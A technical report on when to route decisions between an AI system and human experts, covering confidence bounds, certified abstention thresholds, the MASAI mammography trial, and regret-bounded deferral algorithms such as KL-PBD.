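$$\frac{1}{400}\sqrt{44 + 20 - \frac{(44-20)^2}{400}} \approx 0.0198,$$

which gives a 95% interval of 0.021 to 0.099. With free deferral the radiologist should get these scans, and the default doesn't matter. If the two had been tested on different sets of 400 scans, the interval would be wider, at 0.011 to 0.109.

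To account for the cost of deferral, $c$, the router defers if the whole interval lies above $c$ and lets the AI decide if the whole interval lies below $c$. The default applies only if $c$ is inside the interval. Here the router would still defer at a cost of 0.02, but only just, while at a cost of 0.05 it would use the default for the scans.

The same distinction exists in decision theory. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls choosing one option over another "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set, which is Bewley's criterion. It calls the choice "subjectively rational" if the option's lowest expected utility across those priors is at least as high as the other's lowest, which is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin criterion. Bewley's criterion compares the expert with the AI under one prior at a time, as a bound on the difference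 does, while maxmin may compare the expert's expected utility under one prior with the AI's under another.

The same uncertainty can affect both the human and the AI. Suppose nobody knows how many difficult scans will arrive next month. If there are few, the radiologist will be right on 92% of scans and the AI on 85%. If there are many, the figures will be 80% and 73%. The ranges overlap, but the radiologist is seven points better either way.

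### Certifying a threshold for the AI

Many routers of this kind make the human the default and let the AI answer only when its confidence is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, someone has to show that the AI's error rate on the cases above it is low enough. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, does this with a bound that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Unlike the Wilson interval, it uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a normal approximation, so it is valid for any sample size. The procedure has five steps:

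1. Collect some questions with known answers (Shen used 200), and have the AI answer each one and state its confidence.
2. Pick a threshold and keep the questions on which the AI's confidence reached it. Call their number $n$, and the number of wrong answers among them $k$.
3. Find the error rate $r$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would be just improbable enough to rule it out. With 95% confidence, $\delta = 0.05$ and the upper bound is the $r$ that solves
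$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}r^i(1-r)^{n-i} = \delta.$$
4. Certify the threshold if this upper bound is no higher than the error rate the organisation is willing to accept.
5. Repeat for every other threshold, and use the lowest one that passes, because it lets the AI answer the most questions.

If the AI made no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-r)^n = 0.05$. Twenty correct answers out of 20 give an upper bound of 13.9%, and 200 out of 200 give 1.5%.

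The last step needs a correction. Each threshold has up to a 5% chance of passing when it shouldn't, so trying 20 of them gives luck up to 20 chances. Shen divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, which keeps the total chance of a false certificate below 5%. The table shows how many errors the AI can make if all 200 questions are above the threshold:

| Accepted error rate | One threshold, fixed in advance | Best of 20 thresholds |
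|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 errors (15%) | 24 errors (12%) |
| 10% | 12 errors (6%) | 8 errors (4%) |

Twenty is realistic, since the models in Shen's study used about 20 distinct confidence levels on average.

Shen tested 11 small open-weight models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge consists of grade-school science questions, and TruthfulQA has questions written so that common misconceptions point to wrong answers. Of the 22 pairs of model and task, three received a certificate at a 20% limit:

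| Model and task | Share of test questions the AI answered | Error rate on those questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B on ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

At a 10% limit, no pair did.

Some of these refusals were clearly due to the small sample. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on only 8.2% of all the ARC test questions, so it could have answered every one and stayed within the 10% limit. With 20 thresholds to choose from, certifying a model with that error rate would take about 2,200 calibration questions instead of 200. At the 20% limit, Gemma3-12B got no certificate on ARC, although it was wrong on only 10.8% of the test questions. A model with that error rate would still make more than 24 errors, too many for a certificate, in about a quarter of 200-question samples.

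On TruthfulQA the bigger problem was the confidence signal. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tasks, including models that did no better than guessing. One question that Qwen2.5-14B did pass on was about domestic violence law. The model gave a wrong answer with 90% stated confidence, which Shen's calibration step converted to 69.6%, just under the 70.2% threshold.

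Shen calls refusal "the correct default in high-stakes settings" because it returns the decision to a human. But the certificate compares the AI with a fixed limit, and the study did not measure human accuracy. The certified Qwen2.5-14B leaves 56% of the TruthfulQA questions to a person. Given its overall accuracy of 78.5%, it would have answered about 73% of those questions correctly. Deferring them helps only if the person's accuracy is far enough above 73% to justify asking. Otherwise the result is over-deferral, which can happen with any rule that sets a bound only on the AI.

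The certificate also assumes that future questions come from the same mix as the calibration questions. To see what happens when they don't, Shen took thresholds chosen on ARC for a 20% limit and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models went over the limit, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. Llama3.1-8B was wrong on almost half the questions it answered. Three of the five had no certificate on ARC, but the two Qwen models that did also went over, by 1.3 and 10.8 points. Recalibrating the confidence scores on TruthfulQA brought Gemma3-12B from 12.6 points over to 0.9, but Llama3.1-8B stayed about 30 over because its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

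### Two thresholds for an AI judge

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) extends the method to a router with two stages. An AI judge decides whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct. If the judge's uncertainty is below a first threshold, the router accepts its verdict. Otherwise the judge searches the web and judges again, and the router accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is below a second threshold. The router marks the remaining cases for human review, although the study included no human reviewers.

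For a fixed pair of thresholds, the Clopper-Pearson bound works as before. The cases are independent and each accepted verdict is either right or wrong, so the errors can be counted together regardless of which stage produced the verdict. With Qwen3-8B as the judge and a 20% limit on errors, the web search raised coverage, the share of cases the judge settles without a human, from 7% to 82% on one question set, NQ-Open.

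However, the main results don't correct for the search over thresholds. Each calibration set had 1,000 questions, so there could be up to a million pairs to choose from. In an appendix, Badshah and colleagues divide $\delta$ by the number of pairs and report the coverage again:

| Question set | Coverage without the correction | Coverage with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 100% | 100% |
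| TriviaQA | 100% | 93% |
| HotpotQA | 74% | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 82% | 5% |

The correction reduces coverage most where the judge's error rate is close to the limit. On NQ-Open, the judge is wrong on about 21% of all questions even after searching the web. At a 10% limit, the correction reduces coverage to 1% or less on all four sets.

Badshah and colleagues defend the uncorrected figures because the observed error rate stayed within the limit in every configuration. Those rates are averages over 100 random splits of the data, while the guarantee is meant to hold for the particular split a user has. With an average of 18% and a typical spread of one or two points, individual splits could exceed 20%. But the correction is also far too strict. It treats every pair as a separate chance to pass by luck, although neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases. The coverage that a valid guarantee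 could achieve lies between the two columns, and Badshah and colleagues expect it to be closer to the uncorrected one. A small grid of thresholds fixed in advance would avoid most of the problem.

Their thresholds did keep the average error rate below the limit in one test with changed search results. About three months after the original searches, the team repeated them for two of the question sets, and fewer than half of the top three pages were the same. But the new pages were about as useful as the old ones, whereas Shen's move from ARC to TruthfulQA changed how often the models were right.

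### A margin for being slightly worse

A hospital that changes its process only for something proven better will reject methods that are just as good and save a lot of work. Medical researchers handle this with non-inferiority trials. Before the trial, they set a margin, the largest loss they would accept in exchange for the new method's other benefits. The new method passes if the confidence interval rules out a loss greater than the margin. Similarly, a router that defaults to the human would let the AI take over once the upper bound on $a_E - a_M$ falls below the margin. The margin then serves as $c$, the cost of deferral.

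The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used this approach in southwest Sweden and randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each exam. In the other group, an AI system gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of exams at each score. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on exams that scored 8 or more. The 342 exams that the software failed to process received double reading, which was the default.

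The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds after a normal result. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) set the margin at 20% more interval cancers than in the control group, saying they had weighed the cancers against the reading workload. They calculated that 100,000 women would give at least an 80% chance of ruling out a larger increase.

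*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the trial's full results on workload and detection. The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings, or about 920 fewer per 1,000 women. The trial's margin allowed a 20% increase over the control group's interval cancers, which would have been about 0.35 more per 1,000 women. The margin therefore allowed up to one more interval cancer for roughly every 2,600 readings avoided.

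An early safety check instead used an absolute limit, which required the AI group's detection rate to exceed 3 cancers per 1,000 women. After 80,000 women had enrolled, the rate was 6.1, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 6.9. The limit was a weak test because the control group, which had double reading, had a rate of 5.1. The AI group could have passed with a rate of 3.5, almost a third lower than the control group's.

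Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed because the upper end of that interval is below the 1.20 threshold.

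It passed narrowly. The rates correspond to 82 and 93 interval cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. By the usual formula for the confidence interval of a ratio, two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit above 1.20. With a 15% margin, it would have failed on the same data.

The trial's other results strengthen the case made by the interval cancers. AI-supported screening found 338 cancers, against 262 for double reading, and detected 80.5% of all the cancers diagnosed in its group, against 73.8%. Both groups had a specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) of 98.5%. But some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and finding those also raises the detection figures. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that none of the trial's analyses covered overdiagnosis or deaths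 from breast cancer.

The trial also tested both changes together, so it can't separate the effect of using fewer radiologists from the effect of the AI's marks. A meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, so the AI's help probably more than made up for the missing reader. Because at least one radiologist read every exam, the result does not show that the AI could safely report any of them alone.

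Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started to use the method. They would still be waiting if a rule had required proof of fewer interval cancers. If the ratio had stayed at 0.88, that proof would have required a trial about five times as large, with roughly 560,000 women.

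## The case for deferring more while evidence is thin

The argument for using the best single estimate rests on the assumption that nobody learns anything from the decision. That is reasonable for one scan, but a hospital routes thousands of scans of the same kind, and each decision also determines what the hospital learns. A rule that makes the best choice on every scan, given the evidence so far, can still do badly over a year if following it stops the hospital from collecting the evidence needed to correct the rule.

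### Feedback that depends on the decision

Selective feedback comes in two forms. Sometimes an organisation learns whether the AI was right only after an expert reviews the case. If a classifier leaves a post online and no moderator looks at it, the platform has no label (a verdict on whether the AI was correct) for that post. In other settings, the organisation learns how good an expert is only by consulting them.

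If the router underestimates an AI whose accuracy is uncertain, it defers cases to experts, whose labels then raise the estimate. If it overestimates the AI, the estimate stays too high because the AI keeps the cases and no expert labels them. The reverse is true when the expert's accuracy is uncertain. The router keeps consulting an expert it overestimates, so it sees the mistakes and lowers its estimate. But it stops consulting an expert it underestimates, so it gets no new evidence to raise the estimate.

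Deferring too little to the expert is a more lasting mistake than deferring too much. A router can guard against it by deferring somewhat more than its current estimates justify, using a lower bound on the AI's accuracy or an upper bound on the expert's.

### A five-case trial

Suppose a hospital can send a certain kind of case to an expert who is right 90% of the time or to an AI that is right 80% of the time. Deferring to the expert carries no penalty. The hospital knows the AI's accuracy but not the expert's, so it sends the expert five cases and then uses its routing rule to assign later ones.

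| Right out of 5 | Chance for a 90% expert | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.0% | 1.00 | 0.57 to 1.00 |
| 4 | 32.8% | 0.80 | 0.38 to 0.96 |
| 3 | 7.3% | 0.60 | 0.23 to 0.88 |
| 2 or fewer | 0.9% | 0.40 or less | upper end 0.77 or less |

A rule that compares success rates gives every later case to the AI if the expert gets three or fewer of the five trial cases right, which happens to 8% of these experts. They get no more cases, so their records never change. Four out of five is a tie with the AI, and if ties go to the AI, as they must once deferral costs anything, the rule excludes 41% of the experts. Using the posterior mean with a uniform prior excludes the same 41%, because four out of five gives an estimate of 5/7, or 0.71, which is below the AI's 0.8.

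An expert who passes the trial can still be dropped later. Someone with four out of five cases right who misses the next one falls to 4/6, and the router stops sending them cases. If the router compares success rates after every case, about 30% of experts who are truly 90% accurate eventually fall below the AI and stay there, or 50% if ties go to the AI.

The 95% lower bound excludes all of them. Even a perfect score in a five-case trial gives a bound of only 0.57, and an expert would need 16 correct answers in a row to get it above 0.80.

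A rule that defers while the upper bound on an expert's accuracy is above the AI's 0.80 keeps consulting the expert who got three out of five, because that expert's upper bound is 0.88. At the end of the trial, the rule drops fewer than 1% of experts whose true accuracy is 90%. It also keeps many experts who are worse than the AI, because 84% of those with a true accuracy of 70% would get three or more right. If such an expert keeps scoring 70%, the upper bound falls below 0.80 after about 62 cases, by which time deferring has lost about six correct answers. Excluding a 90% expert loses six correct answers over the same 62 cases, and then ten more per hundred for as long as cases arrive.

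A sensible prior also reduces the risk of lock-out. With the prior used earlier, equivalent to 20 previous cases with 18 right, an expert who gets three out of five has a posterior mean of 21/25, or 0.84, and the router still defers. Lock-out is worst when the router estimates the expert's accuracy from the five cases alone.

### Learning the AI's accuracy from expert reviews

*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, which a team at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm published in October 2026, deals with the case where the AI's accuracy is the unknown. Its algorithm is called KL-PBD. (PBD stands for "pessimistic Bellman deferral", after a method of solving a series of decisions by working backwards from the last one. KL refers to the way it calculates its bound.)

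In the team's model, at most one question arrives in each round. A large language model (LLM) generates 20 answers to it, and the most common one becomes the LLM's answer. The LLM's confidence level is the number of answers that match it, so there are 21 levels, including one for questions that produce no usable answer. The router receives the confidence level and the number of questions already waiting for an expert. It can return the LLM's answer or add the question to the experts' queue, which has limited space. The experts finish reviews at random times.

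A wrong answer costs $c_e$, each deferral costs $c_{\text{exp}}$, and each waiting question costs $c_{\text{hold}}$ per round. Write $h_j$ for the LLM's accuracy at confidence level $j$. If the router knew it, the best rule with $b$ questions waiting in round $t$ would be

$$\text{defer if } c_e(1-h_j) > M_t(b).$$

The left side is the expected cost of trusting the LLM. $M_t(b)$ is the marginal cost of deferral, which is the expert's fee plus the cost of the extra waiting that one more question will cause. This is the ideal rule from the start of the report, applied to a perfect expert and a deferral cost that rises with the queue.

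The router doesn't know $h_j$, so KL-PBD works as follows:

1. It starts with a lower bound of zero on the LLM's accuracy at every confidence level. Early questions therefore go to the experts unless the queue makes that too expensive.
2. When an expert finishes a review, it records whether the LLM's answer was right. It keeps the number of labels $N_j$ and the success rate $\hat h_j$ for each level.
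3. It sets the new lower bound at the smallest accuracy $q$, no higher than $\hat h_j$, that satisfies
$$N_j\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat h_j, q) \le \log T + \log\log T,$$
where $T$ is the total number of rounds.
4. It recalculates the marginal cost of deferral as if the lower bounds were the true accuracies.
5. It defers the new question if the rule above says so with the lower bound in place of $h_j$, provided the queue has room.

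The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$, measures how poorly a true accuracy of $q$ fits an observed success rate of $p$. It is zero when the two match and grows as they move apart. With more labels, fewer values of $q$ remain plausible.

This bound is far more conservative than a 95% interval. With 100,000 rounds, the right-hand side is about 14, while a 95% interval corresponds to about 1.9. After 20 correct answers out of 20, KL-PBD's lower bound is 0.50, compared with 0.84 for the Wilson bound. If consulting an expert is penalized a quarter as much as an error and experts never have a queue, the LLM needs 49 correct answers in a row before the router lets it answer questions at that level without deferring. The bound is this conservative because the router checks it up to 100,000 times, and one mistaken acceptance can cut off the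 labels that would reveal the mistake.

Shen's certificate also depends on a bound on the AI's accuracy, but that bound stays fixed after calibration. In KL-PBD, each uncertain case that an expert reviews adds a label, which reduces both the uncertainty and the extra deferral it causes.

The low estimates also make the LLM's future errors look worse, which makes places in the queue look more valuable. KL-PBD therefore sometimes accepts an answer that the best policy would defer.

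### How fast the regret grows

Regret here means the total cost over $T$ rounds, minus the cost of the best policy that knows the LLM's accuracies and faces the same queue. With $K$ confidence levels, the KTH team proved two upper limits on it:

$$O\!\left(\frac{K\log T}{\gamma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{KT}\right).$$

The logarithmic limit applies when every accuracy is at least $\gamma$ away from any point where the best decision changes, except for exact ties, which add no loss. Multiplying the number of questions by ten then adds only a fixed amount to the limit. The square-root limit always applies. It roughly doubles when the number of questions quadruples, so the loss per question roughly halves. The tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The team also proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on these growth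 rates in general.

A rule that can lock itself out has no comparable guarantee. It has some chance of losing a fixed amount on every later question, so its expected regret grows in proportion to $T$.

The team also measured how KL-PBD's regret depends on the gap between the LLM's accuracy and the decision threshold, using simulated questions with ten confidence levels and no queue. Across 200,000 questions, regret was 250 when the gap was 0.25 percentage points, 1,596 at 1.9 points, and 439 at 8 points. Regret was highest at the intermediate gap, as in Manski's comparison of treatment rules.

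### KL-PBD against the best single estimate

The tests on real questions used GSM8K (8,792 grade-school maths problems), NuminaMath-TIR (about 9,100 competition problems) and MedMCQA (187,005 multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical exams). The LLMs were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, two small open-weight models. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a deferral, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. In each round, a question arrived and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing one from the queue, which held up to eight. The datasets' answer keys stood in for the experts, so no people took part.

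The greedy version of the algorithm uses the LLM's success rate instead of the lower bound and is otherwise identical. Another baseline treats the confidence score as the LLM's accuracy, so if 15 of the 20 answers agree, it assumes 75% accuracy. The table gives the regret over 100,000 questions, averaged over 100 runs, in units of one wrong answer.

| LLM and questions | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Greedy | Score at face value |
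|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 |
| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 |

The greedy version's regret was between 2.5 and 23 times KL-PBD's. It fails in the same way as in the five-case trial: a few lucky answers at some confidence level make the LLM look good enough, so the router stops deferring questions at that level and gets no more labels for them. Runs that deferred less therefore had higher regret, with correlations between −0.85 and −0.95. With a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on NuminaMath, the regret of single greedy runs ranged from 11, far below KL-PBD's average of about 300, to 10,658. An organisation that deploys one greedy router can't easily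 tell whether its run is a good or bad one.

Most of KL-PBD's regret comes from deferring questions to get labels. When all 20 of Qwen3-4B's answers to a MedMCQA question agree, the answer is right 79% of the time. With no queue, the LLM should keep questions on which its accuracy is at least 75%. Over 50,000 questions, KL-PBD needs about 3,000 labels to establish that this accuracy is above 75%. Each of those deferrals adds 0.04 to the regret compared with accepting the answer, for a rough total of about 120. The measured regret in that setting was 113.

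KL-PBD+ needs fewer deferrals to learn the same thing. It replaces $\log T + \log\log T$ with $\log(O_j/N_j)$, where $O_j$ is the number of questions that have arrived at that confidence level. If one in ten has a label, this is about 2.3, close to a 95% interval. When the LLM answers without review, $O_j$ grows while $N_j$ stays the same, so the bound slowly falls until the router rechecks by sending another question to an expert. KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in all six pairings, as little as a quarter of KL-PBD's, although the general regret limits cover only KL-PBD. So the router needs some extra deferral, but much less than the proofs allow for.

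The last column shows how useful earlier evidence is. On GSM8K, the smaller model's confidence scores were close to its true accuracy, and taking them at face value beat KL-PBD by 146 to 288. On MedMCQA, the scores were almost unrelated to accuracy, and taking them at face value was about 14 to 26 times worse than KL-PBD.

### If the experts can be wrong

All of this depends on the model's most important assumption, that the experts are always right. If they are, a deferred question gets the correct answer and the router gets a correct label.

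In the earlier example, the expert is 90% accurate, the AI is 80% accurate, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that the questions are yes-or-no and there is no queue. The two then agree on 74% of the questions (72% both right, 2% both wrong). KL-PBD would count every disagreement as an error by the AI, so with more labels its estimate of the AI's accuracy would become more certain but settle at 74% instead of 80%. By that estimate, deferral prevents 26 errors per hundred questions, but it actually prevents 10. At the experiments' fee of 0.25, KL-PBD would therefore keep deferring, with fees equivalent to 25 errors per hundred questions.

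The result is over-deferral, and a lower bound on the AI's accuracy can't protect against it. The bound accounts for the chance that a short record is unrepresentative, but this record would be just as misleading however many reviews it included.

### Why an optimistic bound can still miss things

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies a similar problem on a social platform. It cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month for about 15,000 reviewers. When a post arrives, the platform immediately keeps or removes it, and may also queue it for human review. Reviewers in this model see how harmful a post really is and reverse wrong decisions, so they too are always right. A harmful post does damage while it stays up, until the end of its lifetime, after which nobody looks at it.

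When the platform knows how harm varies within each type of post, the algorithm sends a post to review if a constant times the expected loss from leaving it unreviewed is at least the number of posts of that type already waiting. Reviewers then take posts from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly they can review that type. If the platform doesn't know the losses, the obvious approach is to use an upper bound on them, much as KL-PBD uses a lower bound on the LLM's accuracy.

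Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail completely. In their example, the platform knows that half of all text posts are harmful but doesn't know that 95% of videos are. Text posts also have a lifetime 96 times as long as videos. Reviewing a text post therefore saves about 48 times as much as reviewing a video, even under the most generous assumption about what reviewing a video saves. The text queue is always longer, and with probability at least $1 - 2/T$ the reviewers never see a video. Without any labels for videos, the platform continues to estimate their average harm as zero and leaves them all up.

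The upper bound includes what reviewing this video might save, but not what the platform would learn from the label about later videos. Reviewing a short-lived video does little for that video, but a few dozen reviews would show that the platform should remove videos by default, which would make it wrong about 5% of them instead of 95%.

KL-PBD avoids this trap because labels can affect only whether to defer, not the LLM's answer. If deferring a question wouldn't be worthwhile even if the LLM were always wrong, a better estimate of its accuracy wouldn't change the decision. On the platform, however, labels also change what the AI does with posts that nobody reviews.

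The remedy is to send some posts to review purely for their labels. If the platform can't yet tell whether a type of post is harmful on average, the next post of that type goes into a separate queue, and reviewers take it first. This queue never holds more than one post, so it can't swamp the reviewers. Over the whole period, the number of posts that enter it grows only with the logarithm of $T$. With $K$ types and a longest lifetime of $\ell$, the average regret per period is

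$$\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{K\ell} + \frac{K\ell}{\sqrt T}\right).$$

The $\sqrt{K\ell}$ term comes from limited reviewing time and appears in the bound even when the platform knows everything about each type. The other term comes from having to learn about the types, and it shrinks as $T$ grows.

### Several experts whose accuracy is unknown

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which experts can be wrong. For each case, a router chooses between answering itself and consulting one of several experts, some of whom may be unavailable and whose accuracy may change over time. The feedback after each case shows only whether the chosen option was right. It therefore reveals the AI's mistakes when the AI answers, but the router can learn about an expert only by consulting that expert, as in the five-case trial.

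The algorithm explores at random instead of using a bound. In round $t$ it follows its current best guess with probability $1-\gamma_t$ and otherwise picks any available option with equal probability, where $\gamma_t = \min(1/2,\, t^{-1/3})$. The chance of a random choice is therefore 10% at round 1,000 and 1% at round 1,000,000. An expert who starts badly still gets occasional cases and so is never permanently locked out.

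The router gives more weight to results from options it seldom picks, because it has few of them. A result from an option that had a 2% chance of being picked counts 50 times. This makes the estimates correct on average but very noisy, which is partly why the regret bound grows as $T^{2/3}$, faster than KL-PBD's $\sqrt T$. With ten times as many cases, the bound is 4.6 times as large instead of 3.2. Dang and colleagues also get $\sqrt T$, but only if one option is almost certain to be the best in every case. Both results compare the router with the best fixed linear rule.

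In their main experiment, the router assigned one of four topics to each of 100,000 Reuters news stories. Each of three simulated experts knew two topics and guessed on the others, and the topics they knew shifted during the run. The router's accuracy rose over time, and the experts it consulted were mostly right on the stories it sent them. To reach that accuracy, it made about 6,000 decisions at random. When all three experts were available, the router could choose one of the four topics itself or consult one of the experts, so more than half of those random decisions assigned a topic without using the story's content or an expert's judgment.

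### Who pays for the learning

The obvious objection to exploring is that it uses expert time on cases that don't seem to need it, and may give some people a worse decision now so that others get a better one later.

How much expert time exploration wastes depends on whether the router accounts for the queue. The KTH team tested two exploring algorithms that ignore the queue, using Qwen3-4B on 50,000 MedMCQA questions. When the experts finished a question in only one round out of five, the queue was full in 41% to 56% of rounds. The two algorithms had regrets of about 10,100 and 8,600, compared with 66 for KL-PBD and 36 for KL-PBD+, which account for the queue. When the experts finished every question before the next one arrived, ignoring the queue made no difference.

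Expensive experts also slow the router's learning. In a simulation where a wrong answer carried a penalty of 2, raising the expert's fee from 0 to 1 cut the share of deferred questions from 49% to 19%. KL-PBD's regret rose from 72 to 432, partly because the router received fewer labels.

An organisation could instead set aside some reviewers to label cases separately. Lykouris and Weng argue that this arrangement wastes capacity because it can't adapt when more posts arrive, whereas an ordinary review both corrects a live decision and produces a label.

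Whether deferring a case to gather evidence harms the patient depends on whose accuracy is uncertain. If the AI's accuracy is uncertain and the experts are reliable, the patient gets the better reader, though deferral adds a fee and a delay, and the delay can do harm. If the expert's accuracy is uncertain, the case goes to someone whose record so far looks worse than the AI's, and the patient gains nothing from what the hospital learns. The hospital can avoid giving patients a worse reading for the sake of evidence by letting the AI's verdict stand while the expert also reads the scan. This takes just as much of the expert's time, and someone still has to establish the correct answer later.

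The case for exploring is also stronger when more questions are still to come. Over 10,000 questions, the greedy version did slightly better on average than KL-PBD in four of the nine pairings of model and dataset, because it used fewer labels and its mistakes had little time to add up. With Qwen3-0.6B on NuminaMath, the greedy version's regret was 141 and KL-PBD's was 188. Over 200,000 questions, the greedy version's regret rose to 2,584, while KL-PBD's rose to only 533. KL-PBD+, which explores less than KL-PBD, was ahead of the greedy version in all nine pairings at 10,000 questions.

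## The case for acting on the whole range of uncertainty

A radiologist who got 17 out of 20 test scans right has a 95% lower bound on accuracy of 0.64, and so does one who got 670 out of 1,000 right. If the AI is right on 80% of these scans, the radiologist with the short record may well be better than the AI, while the one with the long record almost certainly isn't. A router that stores only the lower bound would treat the two radiologists the same, and one that stores only the success rate would treat 17 out of 20 the same as 850 out of 1,000. The argument for keeping the whole range is that any single number discards information the router could use.

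By the linearity argument, the spread of the expert's possible accuracy can't change the best choice when a case must go to either the AI or the expert and nobody learns from the result. Knowing the spread becomes useful when there are other options, such as testing the expert further, asking both, or dividing the cases between them.

Whether further testing is worthwhile depends on how uncertain the radiologist's accuracy is. For the radiologist who read 17 out of 20 scans correctly, knowing the true accuracy would avoid the loss calculated earlier of about 2.5 correct answers per hundred scans, so it is worth up to 25 correct answers over the next thousand. At a cost of 0.02 per reading, another 246 test scans would cost the equivalent of about five errors. The same test would not be worth its cost for a radiologist who read 170 out of 200 correctly, because knowing the true accuracy would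 save only about half a correct answer per thousand scans.

### Giving the router the estimate and its spread

Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, built a router that receives both the expected accuracy of an expert and the uncertainty around it. They wanted it to work with experts it had never met in training, such as a newly hired radiologist. It works like this:

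1. The expert answers a small set of cases with known labels. In the main experiments there were about 15 for each class (each possible diagnosis).
2. For each class, the method counts the cases, $n$, and the expert's correct answers, $t$. It uses a Beta-binomial model, which treats the number of correct answers as binomial and describes the unknown accuracy by a Beta distribution. With a uniform prior, the mean $\mu$ is the familiar $(t+1)/(n+2)$, and the variance is
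$$ \sigma^2 = \frac{(t+1)(n-t+1)}{(n+2)^2(n+3)}.$$
3. If experts rate their own accuracy in a class, the method can use this as a prior. At the recommended setting, an expert who claims 95% accuracy with a confidence of 0.9 gets the equivalent of 7.2 extra cases, which raises the starting mean from 0.50 to 0.85.
4. For each new case, the router receives six numbers. Two are the AI's confidence in its own top answer and in the expert's best class. The other four are the expert's mean and variance in those two classes.
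5. A neural network converts the six numbers into a score for deferral.

The standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.080 for a record of 17 correct out of 20 and 0.025 for 170 out of 200. The mean alone would be enough if the prior were right, but a uniform prior is often wrong. From the mean and variance together, the network can infer the record's length, and it could learn from the training experts how much weight to give a short one.

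The network never sees the expert's name or the names of the classes, which is why Strong and colleagues call the method expert-agnostic. Experts also don't have to label the training images, so on one dataset each expert labelled 120 images instead of 12,079. The training loss resembles Mozannar and Sontag's, but it rewards deferral when the true label is the expert's best class, whether or not the expert would have got that image right. The reward is weighted by $\mu - \sigma$, a mild lower bound.

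This shortcut changes the rule that the router learns. Strong and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the router defers when the probability of the expert's best class, multiplied by the expert's accuracy on that class, is at least as high as the AI's highest class probability. For a specialist who is right 95% of the time, the product is always lower, so the router would never defer. A hospital can still use the scores to rank cases if it sends a fixed share of them to experts. Strong and colleagues evaluate the scores this way, averaging the system's accuracy over every share from 0% to 100%.

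### Experts the router has not met

Their main comparison is with learning to defer to a population, an earlier method that also gives the router a sample of the expert's past answers. But a neural network compresses those answers into a list of numbers with no stated meaning and no explicit measure of uncertainty. Nalisnick's *Learning to Defer to One, Multiple, or a Population of Expert(s)* illustrates the method with artificial data in which one cluster of cases is difficult for the AI. The router defers the whole cluster to an expert who is right 95% of the time and none of it to one who is right 1% of the time.

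Strong and colleagues tested both methods on images of skin lesions, blood cells, retinas and liver tumours, with simulated experts. Each expert was always right on one class. On the others, the expert gave the right answer with a set probability and otherwise guessed. The table shows average system accuracy when that probability was 20%. An expert counts as unfamiliar if no expert used in training had the same speciality.

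| Dataset | Familiar: expert-agnostic | Familiar: population | Unfamiliar: expert-agnostic | Unfamiliar: population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Blood cells | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Retinas | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Liver tumours | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The largest gain, 28% in relative terms, was on the blood-cell task with unfamiliar experts. The two methods performed almost equally with familiar experts. With unfamiliar ones, the population method did no better than a baseline that models only the average expert. When the experts were less specialised, with an 80% probability of being correct outside their own class, the lead on unfamiliar experts was three points or less.

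These specialists are unusually easy to identify. Strong and colleagues prove a bound under which 24 test cases per class are enough to find such a blood-cell expert's best class with 95% confidence. If the best class were only 20 points ahead of the others, the bound would require about 290 cases per class.

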